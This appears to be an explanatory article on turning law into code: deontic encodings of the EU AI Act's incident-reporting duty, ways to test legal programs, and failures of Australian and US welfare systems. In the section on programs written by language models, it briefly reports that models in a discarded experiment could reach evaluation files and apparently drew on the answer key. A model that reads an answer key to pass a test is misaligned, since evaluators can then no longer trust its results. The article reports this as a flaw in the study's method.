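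The deadline program calculates a number but cannot represent that someone *must* report. Deontic logic adds operators for obligation ($[O]$), permission ($[P]$) and prohibition ($[F]$, for "forbidden"). Article 73 contains all three kinds of rule: a provider must report a serious incident, may submit an incomplete initial report, and, until it has informed the authorities, must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation.

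The operators separate what a provider should do from what it does. If a programmer encodes the duty as the plain implication "if there is a serious incident, the provider reports it", an unreported incident contradicts the rule. With $[O]$, the duty still holds and the missing report breaches it. The choice of operator also matters, because a provider that submits no initial report breaches an obligation to submit one but not a permission. The Act says that a provider "may" submit an initial report, but the draft guidance says that one "should be submitted" if timely reporting requires it. A programmer who copied the guidance could turn the permission into an obligation.

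Deontic rules have exceptions like any others, which is why legal encoders often use a "defeasible" version, in which one rule can defeat another. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, a study of encoding with language models, take examples from an Australian telecommunications code. A supplier must not close a customer's complaint, but it may do so if the customer consents:

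$$r_1:\ \text{complaint} \Rightarrow [O]\,\neg\text{close}$$

$$r_2:\ \text{complaint},\ \text{consent} \Rightarrow [P]\,\text{close}$$

Without a ranking, the two rules clash whenever a customer consents. The encoder therefore states that $r_2$ is superior to $r_1$. To prove a conclusion, the program must find a rule that supports it and show that every rule for the opposite conclusion either does not apply or loses to a superior rule. If the encoder forgets the ranking, the program can prove neither that the supplier must keep the complaint open nor that it may close it. For a safety duty, this is riskier than Catala's error message because a user could take the failure to prove a duty to mean that no duty exists.

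### Duties that arise from a breach

Some duties arise only when someone has broken another duty. The EU's data protection regulation, for example, requires a company to notify the regulator of a personal data breach within 72 hours where feasible. If the company takes longer, it must give reasons for the delay.

Standard deontic logic cannot represent this consistently. Let $r$ mean that the company notifies in time and $e$ that it explains its delay. The law imposes $[O]\,r$, and if the company is late, it also imposes $[O]\,e$. A company can explain a delay only if there was one, so $e$ implies $\neg r$. In standard deontic logic, a duty to do something extends to whatever that act logically implies. A late company therefore has a duty to be late, $[O]\,\neg r$, which contradicts its duty to be on time.

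Defeasible deontic logic avoids this with *compensatory obligations*. The encoder writes the duties in order, first to notify within 72 hours and second to notify late with reasons. The second duty takes effect only if the company breaches the first, and fulfilling it does not erase the breach. The program can then distinguish a company that complied, one that was late but gave reasons, and one that never notified anyone.

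A simple predicate for Article 73 does not capture this distinction. From day 16 it returns "false" both for a provider that reports on day 17 and for one that never reports. The article has no clause on late reports, but the duty in paragraph 1 has no end date, so the natural reading is that a late provider must still report. A programmer can represent this without deontic logic by adding a separate output, "report still due". Full deontic logic becomes worthwhile when many duties, permissions and remedies interact and the programmer wants to check them for contradictions.

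### Which version of the law applies

A legal rule has separate dates for its adoption, its entry into force (when it becomes part of the law) and its application (when people have to comply). According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, the Council adopted the 2026 amendment to the AI Act on 29 June and it entered into force on 27 July. Most of its changes to people's duties apply later.

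The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices. The ninth covers "nudification" apps and similar systems, and it took effect only in December 2026. Suppose a company offered such an app in November and withdrew it on 1 December. A program that checks the case today against all nine prohibitions would report a breach of the AI Act that never took place. It needs the version of the law that governed the date of the facts, whatever the date on which it runs. If $s_v$ is the day on which version $v$ becomes applicable and $e_v$ the day on which a later version replaces it, the program should use $v$ for facts on day $t$ when

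$$s_v \le t < e_v$$

The programmer still has to decide which fact supplies $t$. The high-risk duties for listed uses begin on 2 December 2027. A hiring system might cause a serious incident on 30 November 2027, and its provider might find out on 3 December. The duty to report applies if $t$ is the date the provider found out, but perhaps not if it is the date of the incident. Article 113, which sets the Act's dates, does not address this.

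Even the value of $s_v$ can be uncertain. The European Commission announced the draft guidance in *AI Act* (2025), and at that time expected the Article 73 rules to apply from August 2026. A separate clause then delayed the duties for AI in regulated products until August 2027. The 2026 amendment replaced that clause, and Digital Policy Alert concludes that incident reporting has applied to many of these products since 2 August 2026. A more plausible reading ties the reporting duty to the postponed classification rules, and under that reading nobody has to report incidents yet. A programmer should record the chosen reading beside the date, because the two readings give opposite answers for an incident in October 2026.

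The program also has to keep old versions of the law. A compliance plan written in June 2026 that gave August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties for listed uses was correct at the time. To audit that plan, a reviewer needs to know both which version of the law the program contained then and which version governs the facts now.

### How much law people have encoded

Merigoux and colleagues encoded the whole French family-benefits calculation in Catala. The program counts a household's dependent children and sets a base amount from the household's income and location. It then adjusts the amount for custody arrangements and applies special rules for cases close to an age or income limit. The calculation is based on 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. The program has 83 definitions and rules in about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. Once compiled,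 it calculates a household's benefits in half a millisecond. While encoding the law, Merigoux and colleagues also found an error in OpenFisca, an existing program for the same benefits.

Section 121 went more slowly. In four two-hour sessions, programmers and tax lawyers encoded about 15 percent of it, including the core exceptions. The team nevertheless thinks a small group could encode the entire US tax code in a few years. That seems optimistic, though a lawyer on the project considered Section 121 one of the code's hardest parts. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that experienced encoders using other notations manage four or five pages a day and risk burning out.

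The French income tax program is far larger than the family-benefits program. In 2021 it had about 80,000 lines in the tax authority's own language, plus 6,000 lines of C. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2021) describes Mlang, a new compiler for that language, and reports that the authority was officially moving to it. Mlang lets the authority run its existing rules with modern tools, but does not translate them into Catala. The two 2021 papers therefore do not show that the authority used Catala for the income tax, and they are too old to establish what it uses in 2026.

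### Choosing a notation

A programmer can encode an AI safety duty in several kinds of notation. The incident that destroys a substation and kills a patient shows some of the differences between them.

| Notation | What it expresses well | Result when both limits apply | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose code, such as Python | Any calculation | Usually the limit in whichever branch comes first | Programmers |
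| Logic program, such as Prolog | Chains of conditions, with the reasons for each answer | Can return both limits as answers | Programmers trained in logic |
| Catala | Calculations with general rules and exceptions | An error that identifies the clash | Programmers; lawyers with some help |
| Decision table | Combinations of a few conditions | An error or the first matching row, depending on the settings | Most professionals, if the table is small |
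| Defeasible deontic logic | Duties, permissions, prohibitions and breaches | Both duties, since a report within two days satisfies both | Specialists in logic |
| Policy engine, such as Open Policy Agent | Whether to allow or block an action in a running system | An error or a preset priority, depending on the engine | Software and security engineers |

Logic programming has the longest history in this field, but Merigoux and colleagues note that it was never widely adopted by the large organisations that run legal software. They blame the difficulty of translating law and the distance between lawyers and programmers. Some products try to close that distance by letting lawyers write the rules themselves. Catala's designers reject this because they think writing maintainable code takes a software engineer. They want programmers to write the code while lawyers review it.

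For the Article 73 deadlines, a decision table is probably the best starting point, because a lawyer can see the disputed cell and decide what belongs there before anyone writes code. Catala becomes more useful as exceptions build up across articles, and a policy engine suits duties that software can enforce immediately, such as blocking the deletion of logs less than six months old. Catala's designers intend it for law that leaves little to judgement, such as taxes and benefits. In the AI Act, the provisions that fit this description are mainly those on dates, roles, retention periods and numerical thresholds.

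## Testing whether the program matches the law

A program can run without errors and still misstate the law. Testers normally check software against a specification, but here the specification is a statute whose meaning may be in dispute. They therefore need an *answer key*, a set of correct outcomes to grade the program against. If the programmer writes the key, it will contain the same misreadings as the program, and the program will pass. The methods below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest evidence, based mostly on how much the answers come from someone other than the programmer.

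### Review by lawyers

The simplest check is for a lawyer to read the code beside the statute. Catala's designers rely on this, and *Catala* reports a small trial of it with 18 graduate law students in Paris, none of whom had programmed before. After a briefing, the students read the code for the opening of Section 121, the US tax exemption for home sales. They filled in a questionnaire, spent 15 minutes asking the designers questions, and filled it in again. In the second round, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says. Two of the seven spotted a bug the designers had planted by replacing a "less than or equal to" sign with "greater than or equal to".

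The designers found this very encouraging for students with a two-hour introduction, but five people were willing to certify code with a reversed condition. Practising tax lawyers would probably do better, since these students did not know US tax law. Even so, a few test cases would probably expose a reversed comparison more reliably than a reader would. Lawyers' time is better used looking for a missing exception or a term the programmer has read too broadly.

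### Independent encoders

If two people encode the same provision separately, any difference in their results points to a mistake or an ambiguity in the text. In late 2020, three legally trained research assistants in Australia tried this on the Copyright Act, using a version of defeasible deontic logic. In the first week, each encoded four exceptions to copyright infringement alone, including fair dealing for research or study. They then met for two hours to agree on key terms, and separately encoded three other sections. For each pair of coders, the researchers counted the terms and rules in common as a share of the average number written.

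| Average similarity | Week 1, before agreeing on terms | Week 2, after agreeing on terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Rules | 0% | 1.01% |
| Terms, after the researchers tidied the code | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, after the researchers tidied the code | 16.85% | 38.72% |

Much of the early disagreement was about names, since tidying alone raised first-week agreement on terms from 4 to 40 percent. The second week's improvement may also be partly due to the different sections. The measure compares how the coders wrote the rules, not the answers the rules give. For example, coders can write "If A or B, then C" as one rule or two and get identical results.

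Some differences did matter legally. One coder treated "research or study" as a single condition and another split it in two, which fits better with an Australian judgment that considered research and study separately. Testers can find such differences by running both programs on the same facts, or by using a solver to search for facts on which the programs give different results.

Encoders can also agree and be wrong. In *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024), fifteen teams each turned an extract from US bankruptcy law into an advice tool. Nine teams consisted only of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The extract covers debts from fraud, family support payments and student loans, which bankruptcy generally does not cancel. Courts do not dispute that each debt must be assessed separately, but only two of the fifteen tools did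 this correctly, one from each type of team. Several teams concluded that a fraudster could escape a debt by taking out a student loan. A majority vote among the tools would therefore have been a poor guide.

Having a law student on the team made little difference, though six teams are too few to measure a modest benefit. The division of work may help explain this. In three of the six mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. In another case, the computer scientist saw an error, ran the tool again with slightly different inputs and said it worked, and the law student agreed to submit it. Escher and colleagues compare the study's conditions to those of hackathons and small nonprofits, and warn against applying the result to companies with long experience of tax software. A team could avoid this failure by having the lawyer write the test cases and compare the answers.

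### Comparison with another implementation

Where another program already applies the same law, testers can give both programs the same cases. Catala's designers compared their family-benefits program with the French government's online simulator and found no discrepancy. The simulator did not handle children in the custody of social services, so the designers also read its source code, which is part of OpenFisca. There they found the error mentioned earlier, which was that OpenFisca had left out a rule lifting the income cap on benefits for families with one child in overseas territories.

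Comparing outputs had therefore missed an error that people found by reading the code, presumably because none of the test households was an overseas family with one child and an income above the cap. This method reveals differences between programs only in the cases that people choose to test.

The other program may be the one that is wrong. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, used TAXSIM, an established research calculator, to check programs for US income tax. For 2018, a hand-written program matched TAXSIM to within a dollar on all 200 invented tax returns. TAXSIM's maintainers had not verified it for 2023, and for that year it combined 2023 figures with some from 2022. It gave one 66-year-old taxpayer a deduction of $15,600 instead of $15,700, applied the old tax rates and overstated the tax by $2,643.50. Changing a correct program to match TAXSIM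 would have introduced an error.

### Official test cases

Test cases from a public authority carry more weight, because the people who administer the law supply the expected answers. Mlang, the compiler for France's income tax code, passed all 476 usable cases that the tax authority's lawyers had written for 2018, according to Bae, and later passed cases for 2018 to 2021. These results are good evidence that Mlang reproduces the authority's calculations, but they cannot show that the authority reads the tax code correctly, since the expected answers rely on the authority's own reading. The 476 cases also cannot cover every combination of conditions in so large a program. Programmers and lawyers at one French administration told Catala's designers that budget limits reduce the number and quality of such cases.

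Testers without official test cases can use court judgments, taking the facts as the input and the ruling as the expected output. The Australian copyright researchers began doing this. Judgments have legal authority, but people tend to litigate difficult disputes, so testers need other tests for the routine cases, which are most of what a program handles.

Courts have probably not ruled on Article 73 of the AI Act yet, since its reporting duty is unlikely to apply before December 2027. The closest substitutes for rulings are the examples in the Commission's draft guidance. A tester can use them but should label them as the Commission's provisional view.

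### Metamorphic tests

A tester may not know the right answer to a case but may know how the answers to two related cases should compare. *Metamorphic testing* checks that relationship. Suppose a program calculates $6,200 in tax for someone with $60,000 in wages. Confirming that figure means working through the tax code. But if the tester raises the wages to $61,000, changes nothing else, and the tax drops to $6,100, the program is probably wrong. If $T(w)$ is the tax on wages $w$ with all other facts fixed, the expected relation is

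$$T(w + d) \ge T(w) \quad \text{for every } d > 0$$

A computer can check this relation for thousands of random taxpayers without anyone calculating the correct tax for any of them. Bae used it and several others for federal income tax before credits. One of the others is that an extra dollar of wages should add less than 50 cents of tax. Another is that a couple with one earner should not pay more on a joint return than the earner would pay as a single person.

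In 2023, Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues applied metamorphic tests to open-source US tax software. They found missing eligibility conditions and unreliable results when the amount on the return was close to zero.

Passing these tests is weak evidence that a program is correct, because a program that charged everyone nothing would satisfy every relation above. The relations must also be checked against the law. If a program includes credits, tax can lawfully fall as wages rise, because the earned income tax credit grows with earnings at low incomes. A tester who overlooked this would report an error in a correct program.

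### Running every reading on real data

A programmer who has encoded several readings of a legal text can run them all on real data to see how much the choice of reading matters. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (Coppola, 2026) does this with the votes from Italy's September 2022 general election.

Italian law first fixes how many proportional seats each party or coalition wins nationally, and then distributes them among 27 constituencies. Within a constituency, each party's share of the seats is usually a fractional number, such as 2.7. The party receives the whole number, and any seats left over go to the parties with the largest fractions. A party that already has its full national total cannot take a leftover seat. The law does not specify the order in which officials should process the constituencies.

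Suppose a party is one seat short of its national total and has the largest fraction in both a northern and a southern constituency, each with one seat left to fill. If officials start in the north, the party takes the northern seat and reaches its total, so the southern seat goes to a rival. If they start in the south, the party takes the southern seat and the rival takes the northern one. Both parties' national totals stay the same, but different candidates enter parliament.

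Coppola tested three readings, which an earlier analysis by Crafa had identified:

- **Sequential:** officials finish each constituency before starting the next.
- **Two-stage:** they assign the whole-number seats everywhere, then the leftover seats one constituency at a time, excluding each party once it reaches its total.
- **Official practice:** they assign the whole-number seats everywhere and decide once which parties to exclude. They then assign all the leftover seats and use a correction procedure in the statute to move any surplus.

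Under official practice, the order of the constituencies matters only if there is a tie. Coppola's program for this reading matched the officially elected deputies by name in 389 of the 391 seats it modelled. The other two seats were among four that the Chamber of Deputies' elections committee was formally investigating.

The sequential reading, run in the order of the official worksheets, replaces four of those deputies with others. When Coppola reversed the order, six deputies lost their seats to others. A thousand random orders produced 560 different outcomes, and 29 percent of them left one or two seats that no rule in the text could fill. The two-stage reading leaves two seats unfilled even in the worksheets' order. Italy had that problem in 1994, 1996 and 2001 under an earlier law that used the same scheme.

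These results do not establish which reading is legally correct. Coppola calls a reading "algorithmically admissible" if it carries out the operations in the text in an order that the text allows. A court would also consider the law's purpose and history, and might well accept only the official practice. The match with the official result is also not entirely independent evidence about the text, because Coppola corrected three details after first comparing names, using the statute or the official minutes to settle each one. One was a calculation that the statute bases on "all the lists". The officials' worksheets included only lists that had qualified for seats, and Coppola's program follows the worksheets.

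A provider subject to Article 73 could use the same method on the conflict between the two-day and ten-day deadlines. It would run both versions on its past incidents and count how often the results differed. If no past incident had triggered both deadlines, the provider would know that the choice rarely matters, though it should still plan for the rare disaster that would.

### Grading against independent records

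Bae's main test compares a program written from Korean law with statements that firms made for their own purposes. The law gives small and medium-sized firms benefits in tax, procurement and finance, and listed firms state in their annual reports whether they have this status. Bae collected 10,901 of these statements from 1,677 firms, each covering one year between 2015 and 2023.

The program's answers matched 89.1 percent of the statements. A program that always answered "yes" would have matched 66 percent. For firms whose revenue was within a fifth of the legal ceiling, the program matched 76.8 percent.

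One transitional provision had a large effect. When Korea changed the size test in 2015, firms that had qualified under the old rules kept their status until the end of March 2018. This provision appears among the amendment's closing clauses, not in the main text of the law. Adding it to the program, along with a minor rule that allows only one grace period, raised agreement for 2015 to 2017 from 83–86 percent to 89–90 percent. Applying the wrong revenue ceilings mattered much less. When Bae used the 2025 ceilings for every earlier year, only 3.5 percent of the size decisions changed. A programmer who updates the numbers in a statute can therefore still miss a clause that affects more cases.

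Bae examined a sample of 60 disagreements to see why the program and the firms differed. About a third of the remaining disagreements seemed to result from ownership rules that the program omits, and about a quarter from grace periods that firms had used up before the data began. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from missing facts, but this conclusion is tentative because Bae classified the cases without the ownership data.

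The records also bear on a disputed reading. Firms that outgrow the limits normally keep their status for a three-year grace period. The transitional provision excludes the firms it covers from this grace period, but it is unclear whether the exclusion is permanent or ends when the transitional protection does. The two readings differ on 189 of the statements. The permanent reading, which Bae had adopted, matched 130 of them, and the temporary reading matched 59.

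This result depended on accurate data. Bae's software had misread about 2 percent of the statements, and before Bae corrected them the split was close, at 104 to 113. Even a low overall error rate can decide a contested provision if the errors fall in the few cases that bear on it.

Bae also used the records to choose when the ordinary grace period starts, which raised overall agreement from 87.3 to 89.1 percent. After a program has been adjusted to fit the records, its agreement with them is weaker evidence that it matches the law. Bae therefore divided the firms in half, chose the starting date using one half and tested it on the other, where it still improved agreement. This guards against fitting the program to a few unusual firms, but it would not reveal a mistake that firms generally make.

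### When practice is unlawful

A program that matches existing practice may still rest on a wrong reading of the law, because the practice itself may be unlawful. For example, a program that reproduced the debts from Australia's Robodebt scheme would have matched the agency's records perfectly and been just as unlawful as the scheme.

Bae accepts that the firms' statements have no legal authority and that a court would decide what the provision means. The argument for giving them some weight is that firms had little to gain by denying a status that brings benefits. The status also depends on the legal criteria, so a firm cannot waive it. A firm that denied having the status was therefore more likely to be applying the law than choosing what suited it.

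The nine firms that claimed the status in all three years in which the readings gave different answers were weaker evidence, because eight of them had simply repeated the sentence from their last report under the transitional protection. But a firm can also deny its status out of caution or because it has misunderstood the law, so what firms say about their status is only evidence about the reading, not proof.

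For AI incident reporting, the same reasoning often leads to the opposite conclusion, because a provider that does not report an incident avoids scrutiny. If providers routinely failed to report incidents with an indirect causal link, their silence would be weak evidence of whether the law required a report. A report that a provider made against its own interest would be better evidence, though some providers will report incidents they did not have to, just to be safe.

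The objection therefore shows that a high agreement rate does not prove that a program matches the law. The comparison is still useful, because a disagreement identifies a case where the program, the record or the practice needs explaining.

### Programs written by language models

Bae also had four language models write programs for the Korean rule from different selections of the law. The planned comparison was between a short list of three main provisions and a fuller selection assembled by Bae's retrieval software. Neither selection was consistently better across the four models.

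Bae graded each program once against the hand-written program and once against the firms' statements. The table shows the average results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the main model.

| Law given to the model | Agreement with Bae's program | Agreement with firms' statements |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller selection | 98.9% | 89.0% |
| Three main provisions, in the version for each year | 96.8% | 88.4% |
| Current law only | 94.5% | 86.3% |
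| None | 93.9% | 86.6% |

The fuller selection led the short list by 2.1 percentage points when measured against Bae's program, but by only 0.6 when measured against the firms' statements. Some shrinkage is inevitable, because a model that copies Bae's program more closely also copies its mistakes. But the lead shrank by more than Bae's estimate of that effect. Using only the hand-written program as the answer key would have overstated the benefit of supplying more law.

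The fuller selection helped where the short list left out a decisive provision. The short list omits the transitional provision, and among firms which that provision covered in 2015, programs by Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with 93.5 percent of the statements when the model had the fuller selection and 34.8 percent when it had only the short list.

A program can also pass tests that assume a disputed reading of the law. Bae wrote properties that any correct program should satisfy and asked the model to repair programs that violated them. One property assumed that the exclusion from the grace period was permanent, so the repair built that reading into the program. In the cases where the first repair changed the answer, the firms' statements matched the repaired program 215 times and the original 170 times. With the uncorrected data, the original had matched more often.

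Bae had to discard the first round of the experiment because the models ran inside the project's own folder, and 33 of 78 logs contained references to files used for the evaluation. In a side test from that round, the model named the correct revenue ceiling every time without being given any law. When it ran in isolation, it named the correct ceiling 60 percent of the time. A model that can reach the answer key may copy it, so the key no longer works as a test.

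### A standard that the program could not apply

German hospitals may perform certain operations only if they expect to carry out a minimum number each year. Bae compared a program based on these thresholds and the listed exceptions with 7,845 decisions by health insurers. The program agreed with between 83 and 90 percent of them, depending on which period's count it used. Insurers allowed the operations in about 92 percent of cases, so a program that always answered "yes" would have agreed more often. The threshold program was still more useful because it identified most of the refusals, all of which the other program would have missed.

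The program went wrong mainly on hospitals that were below the threshold but received permission anyway. A hospital's forecast entitles it to operate unless the insurers have "justified substantial doubts" about the forecast. Among hospital sites that were below the threshold and had no exception, 34 percent received permission for 2021 and 64 percent for 2022, when hospitals could cite the pandemic. The legal standard was in force throughout, so a program that used only the threshold and the standard's wording could not have predicted the change.

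### The order of testing and when to stop

The strongest evidence is not the best place to start. Independent records are expensive to collect, and an ordinary bug can easily look like a legal disagreement. A team can work in this order:

1. Have a lawyer write cases for every exception and for both sides of each threshold, and add any official cases or judgments.
2. Run metamorphic tests on large numbers of random cases.
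3. Have a lawyer compare the code with the statute, including its transitional provisions, to look for omissions.
4. Ask a second person to encode the disputed provisions without seeing the original code, using agreed terms, and run both versions on the same cases.
5. Compare the results with any existing implementation and trace each difference back to the law.
6. Run the remaining readings on real cases to find out which choices affect the outcome.
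7. Grade the program against independent records, keeping some back until the program is final.

The team can't use a single agreement rate to decide when to stop testing. The Korean program reached 89 percent without the ownership rules, while the German program came close to 90 percent but matched fewer decisions than it would have by always answering "yes". The team can stop when it has traced the remaining disagreements to causes that further testing cannot remove. If the program lacks a fact, it needs another input. If the law is unsettled, the team should record the reading it chose and show users where another reading would change the result. If the law requires an evaluation, as the German rule does, the program should pass the case to a person.

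For the AI Act's incident deadlines, a team can complete most of these steps now. Grading the program against independent records must wait until providers have been reporting incidents for some time, and even then the records will omit incidents that providers should have reported but didn't.

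## Errors and lost discretion in tax and benefits systems

Courts and watchdogs have investigated several tax and benefits systems that went wrong, some because a programmer misread a rule and others because the program did what the agency wanted when the agency was breaking the law.

### The law changed and the code did not

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises people on unemployment benefits who miss appointments or don't complete job searches or other compulsory tasks. Someone who collects five demerit points can enter a "Penalty Zone", where the first failure costs one week's payment, the second costs two weeks', and the third cancels the payment. The person then has to reapply and goes four weeks without benefits.

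Until April 2022, the Social Security (Administration) Act said that officials "must" impose these penalties on people who persistently missed tasks without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may". The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later that day. After the change, officials had to decide whether the person had a reasonable excuse and, if not, whether a penalty was appropriate.

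The software still handled only the first decision. Once an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, it cancelled the payment automatically. In simplified form, the agencies needed to replace the first of these rules with the second:

```
# Before April 2022: "must"
if persistent_failure and not reasonable_excuse:
    cancel_payment()

# From April 2022: "may"
if persistent_failure and not reasonable_excuse:
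    refer_to_official()   # who decides whether to cancel
```

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that payment cancellations for persistent mutual obligation failures were unlawful from April 2022 until July 2024, when the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) paused them. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures* reports 985 cancellations affecting 964 people. Of those people, 46 percent were First Nations Australians, who made up about 16 percent of the employment programme's users over roughly the same period.

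An official took part in these decisions, so checking that a process includes a human isn't enough. The official decided whether the person had an excuse, and the software then treated that decision as settling the penalty. The Ombudsman found that officials did not consider the penalty separately on their own initiative either.

DEWR itself had asked for the change to "may", and its staff believed the new wording only described what officials already did. The policy team assumed the department's lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers, who said they had never designed the amendment to support automated decisions, assumed the policy team understood the amendment. Services Australia, the agency that pays the benefits, noticed the missing "must" in April 2021 and told DEWR it was "critically important" to meet about this and other points. The agencies met within days. DEWR then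 wrote that it did not intend to change any processes, and the Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again.

Later checks missed the problem because they relied on the same assumption. DEWR tested the software against its business rules, which nobody had updated. Services Australia's quality reviewers looked for decisions that the legislation did not support, but they too believed it supported automatic cancellation. Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023, while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR then took almost ten months to stop the cancellations, about four of them after it received draft legal advice.

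One test case written from the amended Act would have exposed the mismatch. If someone in the Penalty Zone misses a third task, a morning appointment, without an excuse but attends that afternoon, the correct output is a referral to an official, which the software did not have.

### Compensating people for a decision nobody made

When an agency has ignored a discretion, it cannot correct the cases by rerunning them with better code, because nobody knows what an official would have decided. DEWR reviewed the records of each cancellation and repaid people if the original decision had overlooked relevant information in those records. It invited the others to send more evidence, for example of illness, unstable housing or family violence.

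By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The investigation found the approach neither fair nor reasonable, partly because people had to retrieve old information to correct the government's error.

DEWR has since opened a wider scheme, and it began sending invitations to claim in October 2026. Its *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* extends compensation to people who lost payments for refusing or losing a job, where officials may also have failed to use their discretion properly. A written statement is now usually enough to claim the lost benefits, which partly addresses the Ombudsman's criticism.

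On 26 October 2026, DEWR resumed two other parts of the framework, including payment cancellations for people who do not re-engage with employment services within four weeks. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports that welfare groups had urged the government not to resume them. Cancellations for persistent failures remain on hold until early 2027, while the agencies arrange for people to make the decisions that require discretion.

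### What missing traceability costs

*Traceability* means recording which legal provision each line of code or test implements. People can then find the code that depends on a provision when it changes, and look up which provision authorises a strange line of code.

The compliance framework had no such record. DEWR commissioned a review of the whole system, and Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) names the lack of traceability as the most significant root cause of its problems. DEWR could supply a list of more than 370 business rules, but the list did not consistently link them to legislation or policy. It also mixed rules about people's eligibility with rules that only kept the software running. The reviewers compared 368 of the rules with the code:

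| Result | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear legal or policy basis, and coded as specified | 83 | 23% |
| Only partly coded or partly supported by law or policy | 192 | 52% |
| No legal or policy support, or missing from the code | 62 | 17% |
| No evidence either way | 31 | 8% |

The table is better evidence that DEWR could not show its rules were lawful than that any particular rule was unlawful, and it does not mean that three-quarters of the rules produced wrong decisions. Deloitte describes the comparison as subjective, because the reviewers had to reconstruct links that nobody had recorded. Deloitte reissued the review in September 2025 to correct faulty citations and an inaccurate summary of a court case, but said the findings had not changed.

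Without traceability, DEWR could explain an individual's penalty only by reverse-engineering how the system had processed the case. That makes an appeal harder for both the person and the tribunal. One internal document listed 41 key decisions in the process, and a program made 30 of them entirely by itself.

It also hid errors for years. DEWR reported three "defect issues" that had wrongly penalised 1,326 people, and Deloitte objected to the word "defect". Most of the harm came from faults present since the system launched in 2018. Its designers had mistranslated the rules and the software correctly implemented their design, so checking the program against its specification could not have exposed these faults.

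A useful record for the cancellation rule could be short:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Provision | Section 42AF(2), version in force from April 2022 |
| Reading | An official must decide whether a penalty is appropriate, even if there is no excuse |
| Code | The rule that runs when an official records "no reasonable excuse" |
| Test | Missed morning appointment, attended that afternoon: refer to an official |
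| Owners | A named lawyer and a named programmer |

When a legislature amends a provision, the owners find the code linked to it, write a test case that gives different results under the old and new wording, and run it before the amendment takes effect. A company that had encoded the AI Act's original dates had to do the same when the EU postponed many of them in July 2026.

In Australia, a traceability record would have helped only if someone had to sign a statement that automatic cancellation still implemented "may". Services Australia had already noticed the change of wording and asked about it, and DEWR answered that nothing would change. The agencies now have a joint protocol that sets out who does what when legislation changes, according to *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (2026), a statement by DEWR's head, Duggan.

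### A convenient calculation replaced the legal test

The Australian government began Robodebt in 2015 to recover benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. The law based a person's benefit on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered longer periods, often a whole year. Officials therefore averaged the total across fortnights and treated the average as the person's actual income in each one.

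For example, someone might earn $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year, correctly reporting no income while claiming. Averaging the $26,000 over all 26 fortnights gives $1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden $1,000 every fortnight while on benefits.

The size of the false debt depends on the income test. Suppose that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $150 a fortnight, a simplified version of the Australian rules. On a fortnightly income of $y$, the reduction is

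$$r(y) = 0.5 \times \max(0,\ y - 150)$$

The correct reduction is $r(0) = 0$. Averaging gives $r(1000) = 425$ dollars for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, which creates a debt of $5,525 that the person does not owe.

Averaging can also miss a real overpayment. Suppose someone claims benefits all year and conceals $300 of earnings every other fortnight. The correct debt is $13 \times r(300) = 975$ dollars. The average income is $150 a fortnight, which causes no reduction, so the calculated debt is zero.

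The method works if earnings are steady. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the official inquiry, explained in Austaxpolicy that earnings are unlikely to be steady for people who do not work standard full-time hours. The method fails for students in particular, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. People with irregular work are also the most likely to move on and off benefits, so the government applied the method to a group for whom it was especially unreliable.

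In November 2019, the Australian government conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato. The court's orders recorded that the decision-maker had no material that could support the conclusion that she owed the debt. In the class action that followed, the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on income averaging. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) puts these debts at A$1.763 billion or more, asserted against about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful.

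The government distributed about A$112 million under a first settlement in 2022. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved A$475 million on 23 June 2026, on top of the earlier payments and the refunded or cancelled debts. Claimants who chose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Payments to those who asked for an individual assessment will begin only in mid-2028. SBS reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each.

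A tester could have used the 13-fortnight example above to find the problem. But testing alone would probably not have stopped Robodebt, which went ahead even though government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method did not fit the legislation. It was more important to check what evidence the law required before a debt existed, and to refuse to run the program until it used that evidence.

A related dispute concerns "income apportionment". When a payslip did not line up with a benefit fortnight, officials spread the earnings evenly over the days the payslip covered. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025) estimated that almost three million people owed or had already repaid A$4.31 billion in affected debts. A court had just approved a revised method, which meant recalculating all of these debts. The median debt was only A$330. The debts were 19 years old on average,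 so many people would struggle to find the payslips needed to check the new figure.

### Code decided what the law left to proof

Michigan's unemployment agency launched a system called MiDAS in October 2013. State law treated a benefit claim as fraudulent only if the claimant had intentionally misled the agency. MiDAS looked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported. It sometimes created these mismatches by spreading a worker's quarterly pay evenly across the weeks of the quarter.

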